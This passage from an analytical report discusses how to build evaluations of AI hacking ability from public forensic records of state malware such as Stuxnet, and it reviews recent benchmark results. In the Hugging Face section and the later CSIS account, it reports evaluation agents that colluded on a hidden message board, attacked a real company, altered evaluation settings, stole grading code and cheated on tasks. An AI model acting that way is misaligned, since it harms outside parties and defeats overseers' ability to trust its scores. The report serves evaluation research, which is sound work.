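There is a reasonable case for measuring difficulty in hours, because testers can time people on a task and a shortage of skilled people limits real operations. Just Security cites Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, who found that Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the invasion because the attackers had used up their initial technical resources.

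Even before AI, hours of work were an imperfect measure, because a skilled team can reach the same goal in less time. A high total may mean that the team was inefficient. Tools also change the total. Langner expected programmers to package Stuxnet's methods into point-and-click software, so that later attackers would need far less skill.

AI makes this problem worse because it speeds up some steps much more than others. Suppose AI speeds up programming 15-fold, roughly the gain reported for the analysis of fast16, but doesn't speed up spying or physical tests. Suppose also that two operations would each take 10,000 hours without AI, and that programming makes up 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second. With AI, the first would take about 2,500 hours and the second about 8,100. A scale based on the old hours would rank them as equally difficult, although the second would now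 take more than three times as long.

The 2023 study does not account for this difference. It divides the 10,000 hours by the number of AI copies, their speed and the share of their actions that goes into the attack. By this formula, 100 copies working at five times human speed and devoting one per cent of their actions to the attack would finish in 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. That is plausible for work that many copies can share, such as searching code for flaws, but the formula does not apply to recruiting an engineer with access to Natanz or finding out how long a damaged centrifuge takes to break.

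Forecasts also depend on how testers add up hours. Twenty hackers working for three months put in 9,600 hours between them, but each works only 480. To match them, an AI system might need to sustain one task of 9,600 hours, or run as 20 copies that can each manage 480 hours and coordinate with one another. The full report on autonomous agents cites an estimate that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every eight months. At that rate, using 9,600 hours instead of 480 makes the forecast date almost three years later.

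Counting the remaining hours of human work would be no better as a measure of difficulty. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's software to automate 80 to 90 per cent of a campaign against roughly thirty targets. If AI did the same share of the work in a 9,600-hour operation, people would still have to work 960 to 1,920 hours. The operation would look five to ten times easier by this measure, even though its targets would be no easier to break into.

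The labour that went into past malware is still a useful unit of measurement if testers record when the work was done and what tools people had. They also need separate figures for programming, learning about the target, testing and gaining access. For Stuxnet, the public record contains a rough estimate of the programming labour but almost no hours for the other three.

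## Turning the record into a test of AI hacking

An evaluator with only public material can build a test of AI hacking in six steps. The table shows what published analyses of state malware contribute to each step and what the evaluator has to invent.

| Step | What the forensic record contributes | What the evaluator has to invent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose cases | Detailed accounts of Stuxnet, Flame, fast16 and others | A way to allow for tools nobody has found |
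| Divide each case into stages | What the code did, and in what order | Stages that left no trace in the code |
| Build simulated tasks | The kind of target and the attackers' goal | The network, its software, its staff and its defenders |
| Set the difficulty | Rough estimates of effort | Results from people who attempt the tasks |
| Run the AI system | Nothing | The budget, the tools and the rules |
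| Say which attackers the score matches | The judgement that a state made the original tool | A link between test scores and real groups |

### Choosing cases and dividing them into stages

Google DeepMind made an early attempt to base a test of AI hacking on real attacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types of attack to represent the main threats. They also picked 13 especially damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, Duqu 2.0 and the SolarWinds break-in. Ten of Google's hacking experts read a description of each phase of these attacks and estimated how much time and money a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat it without AI.

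The study looked for bottlenecks, which it defined as phases that use at least a tenth of an attack's resources. Preparing the tools was a bottleneck in nine attacks, where it took 36 per cent of the resources on average. It cost an average of $206,700, or about five months of one person's time at the $500,000 annual salary the study assumed. Symantec's estimate for Stuxnet's core developers alone is 30 to 60 person-months. The study's figure may be lower because it includes much simpler attacks, and because the experts knew from the start what the attackers had done. An AI system that has read the analyses of Stuxnet has the same advantage.

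The historical cases helped DeepMind decide which skills to test. For the tasks themselves, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, to match the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, solved 11 of them, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It could enter only 30 commands per challenge. The tasks did not have to resemble Stuxnet, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the model could have carried out any part of that attack.

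To make tasks more like the original attacks, an evaluator has to divide each attack into stages. Reverse engineering gives a good account of what the malware did after it arrived, but for the earlier stages the evaluator must rely on journalism or invent the details.

Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* offers a list of skills for this purpose, including reconnaissance, building tools, getting in and staying hidden, but leaves out the use of human agents. It separately lists rare advantages, such as breaking standard cryptography or having a major company's internal documents. Flame's forged certificate belongs with these, and the Equation Group's knowledge of hard drives might too.

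Some published plans already set out the stages of an attack. The American non-profit MITRE writes emulation plans, which let defenders rehearse against the known habits of a particular hacking group. One covers APT29, which many analysts attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, the plan's first scenario has ten steps and combines methods from several campaigns. The attackers quickly infect many people's computers, take what they can reach and choose which victims to pursue further. They then switch to stealthier tools on those victims' computers and move on to a second machine.

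### Building the networks

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how the company turns real incidents into tests of whole operations. Irregular's staff note what the attackers decided and what limited them. They turn these notes into an attack tree, which is a diagram of the possible routes to the goal and what each step requires. Then they build a new network with the same structure. The network has working websites, security tools that react to the attacker, and simulated employees, some of whom are easier to trick than others. In some scenarios the model has to find a password in a recorded meeting.

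This is a good way to use the forensic record, because it keeps the logic of a real attack and replaces the details a model might remember. It also avoids rebuilding any malware. But Irregular keeps the scenarios private, so outsiders can't check how closely they resemble the original incidents.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, is the closest of these examples to Stuxnet. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both ranges the attacker starts with access to a network that nobody defends, whereas getting in at Natanz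 reportedly took a human agent.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. This makes the range more realistic but also makes its difficulty harder to state in advance, because the designers don't know which route an attacker will find.

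### Setting the difficulty from human performance

The most direct way to measure a task's difficulty is to time people doing it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on over a third of its shorter hacking tasks and asked for estimates on the rest. It then calculates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method stopped working well in 2026, because the longest task takes an expert only 12 hours and the newest models solved almost all the tasks.

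Hacking contests provide another comparison with people. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in some of that year's hardest contests and reported the results in *GPT-5 at CTFs*. In one contest it finished 25th, between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world, and beat 93 per cent of the human entrants. However, contest puzzles have known solutions, and solving them doesn't require staying hidden for months.

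Testers can also rely on expert judgement. In Irregular's SOLVE+ system, they rate each step of an operation from 0 to 10 on five skills. A newcomer to security research should manage a score below 4, an experienced researcher up to 6.9 and an expert up to 8.9. Higher scores need the best people in the field. Each extra point stands for a roughly exponential increase in difficulty, so Irregular combines the steps with a logarithm:

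score = P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n steps, and P is a rating for planning and coordination across the whole operation. The hardest step usually affects the overall score most, but many easy steps can also raise it. Ten steps that each score 3.0 give a combined score of 5.3 before planning is included, so a series of tasks that a newcomer could do separately requires an experienced researcher when combined.

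Irregular gave the APT29 scenario 5.4, although its hardest step scores only 3.4. By this measure, an experienced researcher could carry out a plan that imitates one of Russia's best-known state groups. This is plausible because MITRE could include only behaviour that analysts had detected and published, and it had already decided what the attacker should do next. An AI system that completed the scenario would match APT29's published behaviour, which is much easier than matching the group itself.

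Irregular also left malware development and physical work out of SOLVE+, reasoning that other benchmarks already measure programming and that AI systems cannot yet act in person. For Stuxnet, this would exclude the physical tests, the human agent and much of the programming.

Tasks that are hard for people may not be equally hard for AI. FrontierCyber is Irregular's set of 226 challenges on current commercial and open-source products. The company grades each challenge by predicted difficulty. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the easy challenges, 15 per cent of the medium ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones. Astra solved 63, 30 and 39 per cent. Neither model's success rate fell steadily from easy to hard, so the grades did not predict difficulty well for these models. The exception was the top grade, "Elite", where neither model solved any challenges.

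The top of the scale is also hard to measure, because no evaluator can time a serving intelligence unit. Former members could attempt the tasks, but they would lack their old agency's tools, informants and colleagues, so their times would reflect the performance of skilled individuals rather than what an elite state unit can achieve.

### Running the model and reading the score

The result depends heavily on how much computation the model gets. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tasks, so that it can compare models over time. It allows up to 100 million on its ranges, and expects that recent models would do better with more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that tests with small budgets understate what recent models can do. A comparison with a state should use a large budget, since a state could afford one.

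Evaluators usually switch off the safeguards that make a public model refuse hacking requests. This is the right way to measure capability, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of disallowed requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testers also have to check how a model succeeded. All five leading models that AISI tested for cheating took shortcuts or broke explicit rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model can also behave differently if it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warns that this has become more common and could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed.

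The last step is to say which attackers the score matches, and the test's conditions should limit the answer. A model that completes The Last Ones has done work that would take an expert about 20 hours, on an undefended network that somebody else had already entered. On RAND's five-level scale, that amount of labour fits level 2, the work of a single professional. To call the result "state-level", a tester would have to show that states need their greater resources for tasks like these.

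### A test based on Stuxnet

The table applies the procedure to Stuxnet, using only the headings of the tasks.

| Task | Does the public record document it? | Can a tester simulate it safely? | What success would prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn how the plant works | Only what the attackers knew, not how they learned it | Partly, with files about an invented plant | The system can work out a plant's design from documents |
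| Get into an isolated network | Partly, from infection records and press reports | Partly, with simulated employees | It can deceive simulated staff, but not recruit a spy |
| Find unknown software flaws | Yes | Yes, on current software in a closed laboratory | It can discover flaws that the makers have missed |
| Obtain trusted certificates | The theft, but not the method | Yes, with an invented company | It can steal a well-guarded file |
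| Spread and recognise the target | Yes | Yes, in a closed network with a harmless marker | It can find the right system and leave others alone |
| Sabotage the machinery | The intended effect, but not the actual damage | Yes, with an invented process unrelated to enrichment | It can adapt to unfamiliar industrial equipment |
| Hide the sabotage from operators | Yes | Partly, with simulated operators | It can falsify what a control room sees |
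| Test the attack before using it | Barely | Only on a model whose behaviour the tester already knows | Little about real machinery |

The best-documented tasks are mostly also the easiest to simulate, because they happen inside a computer. A benchmark built this way would therefore include plenty of coding but very little spying or engineering. If every task counted equally, a system could score well without doing the work that probably required the most resources from Stuxnet's makers.

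The difficulty of the sabotage task also depends on what the tester tells the system. If the tester explains how the invented process can fail, the system only has to write the program. Otherwise, it also has to find the weakness itself, which is closer to what Stuxnet's makers did. The tester could run both versions and compare the scores.

Tests of preparation are the least satisfactory because the tester wrote the simulated plant and knows how it behaves. Stuxnet's makers probably could not fully predict how real centrifuges would react, and a software model cannot reproduce that uncertainty unless someone has already measured the real machine.

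### Where AI stood in late 2026

AI systems now pass many of the tests that evaluators considered hard a year ago.

| Published | Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | DeepMind's challenges | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 of 50 solved |
| November 2025 | A leading hacking contest | GPT-5 | 25th place |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
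| 2026 | CyScenarioBench | GPT-6 Astra | 59 per cent average success |
| 2026 | FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Astra | 86 of 226 solved |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 attempts |

The Zero Energy result is the most striking because GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Even so, it found routes that the designers had not planned. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

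Results for whole operations have also improved quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27 per cent on CyScenarioBench. GPT-6 Astra averaged more than twice that and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. While attempting FrontierCyber, Astra also found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular is reporting them to the makers.

Progress at staying hidden was much slower. On Irregular's evasion tasks, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51. Evasion matters in any comparison with states, since Flame and fast16 stayed out of public view for years. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a target with the strongest available protection.

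### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation was scored.

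The agents also reached OpenAI's own systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes the company's account that on 19 July, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

The intrusion provides evidence unavailable from a simulated network. Hugging Face's systems were live, and nobody had simplified them for a test. The agents also cooperated in large numbers, and Irregular acknowledges that CyScenarioBench does not yet test such cooperation thoroughly. Most importantly, the agents attacked a company outside the evaluation, which a test with an assigned target could not have revealed.

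A single incident is a poor measure of ability because it gives no success rate, and no human team attempted the same break-in under the same conditions. Hugging Face is also a very different target from an isolated uranium plant. An evaluator can still learn a lot from the case, because METR could study the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, while Stuxnet's analysts had no such record of its programmers' reasoning.

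The incident also affects how much evaluators can trust scores. Agents that can read the grading code or change the settings can score well without doing the task. The grading system therefore has to run where the agents can't reach it, and someone should review the logs before accepting a success.

### Why a pass can mislead, and what testers can do

The published analyses are in models' training data, so a task copied closely from Stuxnet could test memory. Public benchmarks already have this problem. The best scores on Cybench, a widely used set of hacking challenges, rose from 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent in November 2025. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* notes that some older models' results had to be lowered because their training data contained material from the test.

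Irregular addresses this by building new networks and keeping them private. A model won't have read the exact answers, but it may still recognise the plan of a famous attack. To check, a tester could prepare two versions of a task, one where the published method works and one where it fails. A much lower score on the second version would suggest that the model was relying on what it had read. Human attackers can read the same analyses, so a separate test of how well a model reuses published methods would also be useful.

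Old targets are also easier than current ones. A flaw that was unknown in 2010 now has a published description and often a working exploit. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, but 39 per cent on a version with flaws from the previous three months. The gap could come from memorisation, from harder flaws in the newer version, or from both. Either way, the older test would have greatly overstated the model's ability to attack up-to-date software.

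The remedy is to keep the goal of the historical attack but replace its target with current products, as FrontierCyber does. But these tests can produce real zero-days, so the testers need a secure laboratory and an arrangement for reporting flaws. The scores also go out of date as companies fix their products.

Most simulated networks have no alert defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested how much this matters by running two exercises with and without an AI defender. Claude Opus 4.6 played both sides. Without a defender, the attacker won both exercises, and in one it needed just over four hours to take full control of 11 of the 13 computers it had found. In some of the defended versions, the defender stopped it from achieving any of its objectives.

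RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to hacking tests, and AISI said in May 2026 that it was working on this. An AI defender is cheap and can run continuously, but it may not behave like a human security team, which can phone a colleague or unplug a machine. A comparison with elite attackers would be more convincing if some runs used human defenders.

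A system that can do each part of an attack may still fail to complete the whole attack. If an operation has ten stages and the system succeeds at each one 90 per cent of the time, it will complete the operation about 35 per cent of the time with one attempt per stage. With up to three attempts per stage, its chance rises to 99 per cent. Failed attempts do little harm to the operation in an undefended network, but in a real one they may alert somebody and end it. The lack of defenders therefore also makes combining the parts look easier.

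Irregular saw this weakness in late 2025, when models often chose good individual commands but lost track of the network or kept following a plan that had failed. It responds by testing whole scenarios and recording the result of each step. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on Irregular's separate tasks in exploitation and network attacks, but 59 per cent on whole scenarios. The gap shows that near-perfect scores on separate tasks are a bad guide to whole operations, though it doesn't measure coordination alone, because the two sets also differ in difficulty.

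### What developers' thresholds require

AI companies publish thresholds of hacking ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists members' thresholds as of January 2026. The table compares the main thresholds with what a test built from public material could measure.

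| Developer | Threshold, in brief | What such a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new flaws | Yes, by comparing people with and without the model |
| Anthropic | Greatly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | The separate skills, but not the destruction |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Only the help, since harm depends on who uses it |
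| Meta | Breaks into a well-protected corporate network automatically | Yes, if the simulated network has realistic defences |
| Microsoft, "Critical" | Helps a novice exploit major flaws, or helps well-resourced experts attack hardened targets in new ways | The first part more easily than the second |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human help | Exploits on real products, and attacks on simulated networks |

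Most of these thresholds concern what a model can do alone or how much it helps less skilled people. The Forum notes that the frameworks generally set no threshold for help to highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although Microsoft's "Critical" level partly covers such help. A developer can therefore apply most of the thresholds without deciding whether its model matches an elite state unit. A benchmark based on state malware would test for that match, though some of its tasks could serve both purposes.

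OpenAI's "Critical" level comes closest to describing elite hacking, and the company decided in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra was the first model to be given this rating. Yet Irregular, which tested Astra with OpenAI, did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. Both judgements could be right, because OpenAI may have used other evidence or a less demanding definition of "hardened". According to Frontier Model Forum, the industry has not agreed on what counts as state-of-the-art security, so two evaluators could watch the same attack succeed and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

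## What the record leaves out, and whether classified access would supply it

People in government already know some of the details that an evaluator has to invent for a test. Outsiders know least about the spying and rehearsals behind an operation, how operations go once they start, what security firms decide not to publish, and what states can do today. Classified access would help somewhat with each of these, though less than one might expect. An evaluator can also measure AI without some of the missing information.

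### Spies and rehearsals

Analysts could tell from Stuxnet's code that the attackers knew Natanz in detail. The valve attack manipulated individual pressure sensors so precisely that Langner joked that whoever supplied the intelligence might also know the head engineer's favourite pizza toppings. But the code does not show how the attackers learned all this or how the malware got into the plant. Public knowledge of both comes from journalists and their mostly anonymous sources.

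The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* has published the fullest account of the human agent, and NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) summarises its first version. In 2000 the AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence service, broke into Iranian defence e-mail, which is how Western agencies learned of the secret project at Natanz. Four years later American and Israeli services asked the AIVD to find a way into the plant. It set up two companies with Iranian employees, references and a history of earlier contracts. The first looked suspicious to the Iranians and never got in, but the second, which installed equipment, did get in. An Iranian engineer working for the AIVD entered the plant several times and collected details of the computers that controlled the centrifuges, which the Americans and Israelis used to adapt the malware. He carried the malware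 in on a USB stick around September 2007.

In January 2024, after two more years of work, *De Volkskrant* changed its account and identified the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer with business in Iran. It had interviewed dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch intelligence services, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). It is unclear how much of the 2019 story about the two companies still holds. Zetter also writes that a Dutch mole installed Stuxnet in the autumn of 2007, but she gives no separate source, so her account may not be independent.

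In June 2012, *The New York Times* quoted a source who said that an Iranian had unknowingly brought the malware in, as ProPublica reported the same day. This earlier account mentions no Dutch agent.

| Published | Who carried Stuxnet in | How | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | An unwitting Iranian | USB stick | An unnamed source, in *The New York Times* |
| 2019 | An Iranian engineer working for the AIVD | USB stick | *De Volkskrant*; four intelligence sources confirmed that the AIVD took part |
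| 2024 | Erik van Sabben | Possibly a water pump | *De Volkskrant*, from dozens of interviews |

These accounts could describe different deliveries, since the attackers released several versions. SecurityWeek reports that Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, would not confirm the water pump account to *de Volkskrant* because the information was still classified.

The code lends some support to the idea of an agent. Langner points out that somebody had to install the early version by hand or pass on an infected project file, whereas the 2009 version could spread by itself. He suggests that the attackers had lost their direct route to the engineers' computers, or that outside contractors they could not reach had set up the motor controls. Van Sabben's death in a motorcycle accident might explain a lost route. DutchNews.nl puts his death two years after the 2007 mission and SecurityWeek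 puts it two weeks after the attack, and either date could fit. But nobody has shown that the attackers depended on him alone.

Journalists have also reported on the rehearsals. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D’Ascanio, 2015), a teaching case on the law of war, reprints much of the 2012 *Times* article. According to participants in the operation, the attackers first sent in a small program to map how the plant's computers controlled the centrifuges. The Americans then tested the worm on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered in 2003. They split the tests among several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear workers would not realise what the tests were for. An earlier *Times* article, quoted in *More Stuxnet News* on Schneier on Security, said that Israel had run nearly identical centrifuges at its Dimona nuclear site. Both articles support Langner's belief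 that the attackers practised on real machines. But the American tests were small, so if the attackers had the full cascade he thinks they needed, it was probably somewhere else.

A person with classified access could fill much of this gap, but only if that access covered the right files. The laboratory workers were not supposed to understand their own tests. The AIVD reportedly did not know the full extent of the operation it was helping, and van Sabben may not have known exactly what he was carrying. *De Volkskrant* also reported that neither the Dutch cabinet nor the parliamentary committee that hears intelligence secrets had learned that a Dutchman planted the malware.

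The committee's own records are consistent with that. In January 2024 it asked for a letter about the press reports and what the government had told the committee, and it held an extra meeting with the interior minister on the 18th, according to the Dutch House of Representatives (2025). The minister said publicly that secrecy law prevented him from discussing any alleged Dutch involvement, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2024). He also declined to answer questions that the government had already refused to answer in 2019. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* argues that the Dutch services are unlikely to have acted independently. If so, even complete access to Dutch files would reveal only one country's part.

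Whether this matters for measuring AI depends on who would be using the system. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a partly built ladder, to which AI adds some of the missing rungs. A state with spies in place doesn't need an AI system to recruit any, so a test of the system's coding could capture most of what the state would gain. A criminal gang, or an AI system acting alone, could fail because it has no agent inside the plant. A single score for "state-level hacking" would hide this difference.

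### How operations go

Nobody outside government can say whether a state's hackers would complete a test like Cooling Tower more often than an AI system does, because states do not publish how often they fail. A malware sample usually comes from an operation that at least infected a computer. Operations cancelled at the planning stage leave nothing to find.

A few official documents on this have come out without a leak. In 2016 US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking organisation, set up a task force against Islamic State (ISIS). The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, asked for the orders after reading about the task force in *The Washington Post* that July. It received partly blacked-out copies the following April and used the references in them to request more documents (Martelle, 2018, *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING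 SYMPHONY*).

Some of the documents that followed describe what went wrong. *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains* (Vavra, 2020) reports that the operation against ISIS's networks was largely successful, but that the operators had trouble collecting data, checking targets and coordinating with other agencies, and that ISIS nearly discovered them at least once. No malware analyst could have learned most of this from a sample. But "largely successful" is too vague to serve as a success rate, and ISIS was a much less protected target than Natanz.

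People inside an agency know more about an operation's results, because they can spy on the victim afterwards. The participants in D'Ascanio's extracts said that intercepted communications showed the Iranians were mystified when centrifuges started failing in 2008. Outsiders could not have learned that from the code.

The same participants said that an attack in the summer of 2010, a few weeks after Stuxnet became public, temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running. But international inspectors' reports date the removal of about 1,000 machines to late 2009 or early 2010. The participants may have had the date wrong, or they may have been describing a separate attack with a version that outside researchers have not found, since the last one Symantec recovered was built in April 2010. An evaluator would have to resolve this discrepancy before calculating a success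 rate for Stuxnet, and the participants' account alone is not enough to do so.

Outsiders have occasionally seen how state hackers react to discovery, as when the Duqu 2.0 operators wiped evidence at Kaspersky. The public record of how AI agents react is already better. According to CSIS, OpenAI discovered weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion that models in training were using shared infrastructure to cheat together on tasks that were accidentally impossible. The company noticed only because the models had caused an outage. It fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attacks.

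The lack of success rates matters a great deal when comparing the reliability of AI systems and states. Classified access would help if the agency had kept count, but the organisers of the NSA's own defence exercise had not. Evaluators can also get a baseline without classified data by giving human teams the same test and number of attempts as the AI systems, and others could repeat the comparison.

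### What firms know and do not publish

Symantec spent three years protecting its customers from the CIA's tools before it published its findings, so security firms know things that the public does not. They have good reasons to wait, such as continuing to watch an attacker or protecting a victim who has asked for privacy. Publishing can also end an operation that a friendly government considers worthwhile.

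On 9 March 2018, Kaspersky disclosed a spying campaign that it called Slingshot. Later that month, CyberScoop's *Kaspersky's 'Slingshot' report burned an ISIS-focused intelligence operation* cited current and former US intelligence officials who said that Slingshot was an active American operation against members of ISIS and al-Qaeda. The officials attributed it to the Joint Special Operations Command and feared that the exposure could endanger soldiers, according to SecurityWeek. One former official thought the operators had probably already abandoned their servers.

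No government confirmed this publicly. Kaspersky was in a legal fight with the US government at the time, so officials had some motive to make it look reckless. But the company did not dispute who was behind Slingshot in its defense. It has always maintained that it protects customers from every attacker. CyberScoop quoted Eugene Kaspersky as saying of this work, "We see it's a fish, and we have to catch it."

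In 2021, Google researchers described a campaign that had used 11 zero-days over about nine months. They published technical details of the flaws but left out who the hackers were and whom they were targeting. *MIT Technology Review* then reported that the hackers worked for a Western government and were running a counter-terrorism operation, which Google's disclosure had stopped. A benchmark designer could build a realistic task from Google's technical details but would not learn from them what the attackers were trying to achieve.

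Sometimes a firm gets hold of material that would answer questions about effort. On 11 September 2014, Kaspersky's antivirus detected the Equation Group's GrayFish on an NSA employee's computer, according to Security Affairs' *Kaspersky provided further details on NSA Incident*. The company said in 2017 that it had collected an archive from the machine containing what looked like Equation source code, and that it had deleted the archive. Source code can contain comments, old versions and failed experiments, which a compiled sample lacks.

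The longest documented delay in publication was by Pangu Lab, a Chinese security research group, which found an Equation Group backdoor called Bvp47 on a computer in China in 2013 and did not describe it publicly until February 2022. In the meantime, the Shadow Brokers leaked a key that helped Pangu Lab test the backdoor and link it to the NSA. In September 2022, Chinese authorities blamed the NSA for break-ins at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. China had a diplomatic interest in both reports, so the parts that other researchers can check deserve more trust than the rest. But Western firms were unlikely to examine those computers, and without the Chinese reports the public would know nothing about either case.

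Politics also affects whose computers a firm can see. The US government ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's products in 2017 and banned their sale in the US in 2024, because it feared that Russia could exploit them. Kaspersky now receives much less telemetry from American machines. It is still well placed to find American tools in Russia and the Middle East, but it is less likely to catch Russian or Chinese ones in the United States. Western firms have the opposite problem because they have few customers in Iran, Russia or China.

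A company's nationality does not reliably predict what it will publish. Symantec is American, and it analyzed Stuxnet and fast16, both of which probably came from the United States or an ally. But Stuxnet was already public when Symantec began work on it, and fast16 was two decades old. The public cannot tell from counting published reports what an American firm does when it finds a current American operation that nobody else has noticed.

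Classified access would do little to fill this gap, because most of what firms hold back is a commercial secret, not a government one. An American with a clearance might see what American companies share with their government, but not Kaspersky's or Pangu Lab's files. An evaluator would probably learn more by signing a confidentiality agreement with a security firm. The national bias does little harm to a benchmark, since its tasks don't have to represent every country fairly. But it would matter if firms tended to hold back the most difficult cases. Google's disclosure is weak evidence that they don't, because Google withheld the political details and published the flaws.

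### What states can do now

Public cases mostly describe old tools, because of the long discovery delays. Even Operation Triangulation is now three years old.

Classified access would help most with this gap. Someone who works with an agency's current tools knows what those tools can do, and reverse engineering by outsiders can't replace that knowledge. But that person would still know other countries' tools only as far as the agency had detected them.

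Companies that run commercial AI systems are a new source of recent information that requires no clearance, because they can see what attackers ask those systems to do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic investigation of a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month, and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. Anthropic could report the attacker's instructions, including a made-up cover story. Reading those is much closer to watching the operation than reading a malware sample is. Anthropic also took only months to publish its account of the Chinese state campaign that ran largely on its software.

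Such reports cover only attackers who use AI hosted by a company that looks for misuse and publishes what it finds. An intelligence agency could run a model on its own computers, and the best units have the strongest reasons to do so. These companies, like security firms, will therefore tend to catch the less careful state groups.

The missing years matter more than they used to. If elite units work with current AI systems, their abilities will improve as the models do, and a classified baseline from 2024 could be nearly as misleading as a public one. Even an evaluator with classified access would then have to keep updating the comparison.

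### The argument for classified access

The US government has acted on the view that public knowledge isn't enough. In October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security that told the NSA to develop classified tests of how much AI models could help with offensive hacking. CSIS says that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or military systems. It wants the US government's AI testing centre to design evaluations with the defence and energy departments, the national laboratories and independent experts.

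Stuxnet is one of the best arguments for this position. The valve attack was by far the more complex of its two attacks, yet Langner thinks nobody might ever have discovered it if the attackers had not left its code in a later version that was much easier to notice. A more careful team would have deleted that code. Outside analysts probably never see the best operations, so the top of a scale based on public cases is too low. An AI system that passed every task on that scale could appear to match elite hackers when it had matched only those whose operations were discovered.

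People with classified access would also know things that outsiders could not discover, however skilled they became. Whoever built Gauss could say what is in the payload that outsiders still cannot decrypt. An agency's staff know which plans they dropped, which defences stopped them and how much a successful operation cost. Without that information, evaluators have to guess how far a difficult hacking task is from a difficult intelligence operation. They could easily err in either direction, calling a model state-level too early or setting a standard that no real agency meets.

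### The argument for the open record

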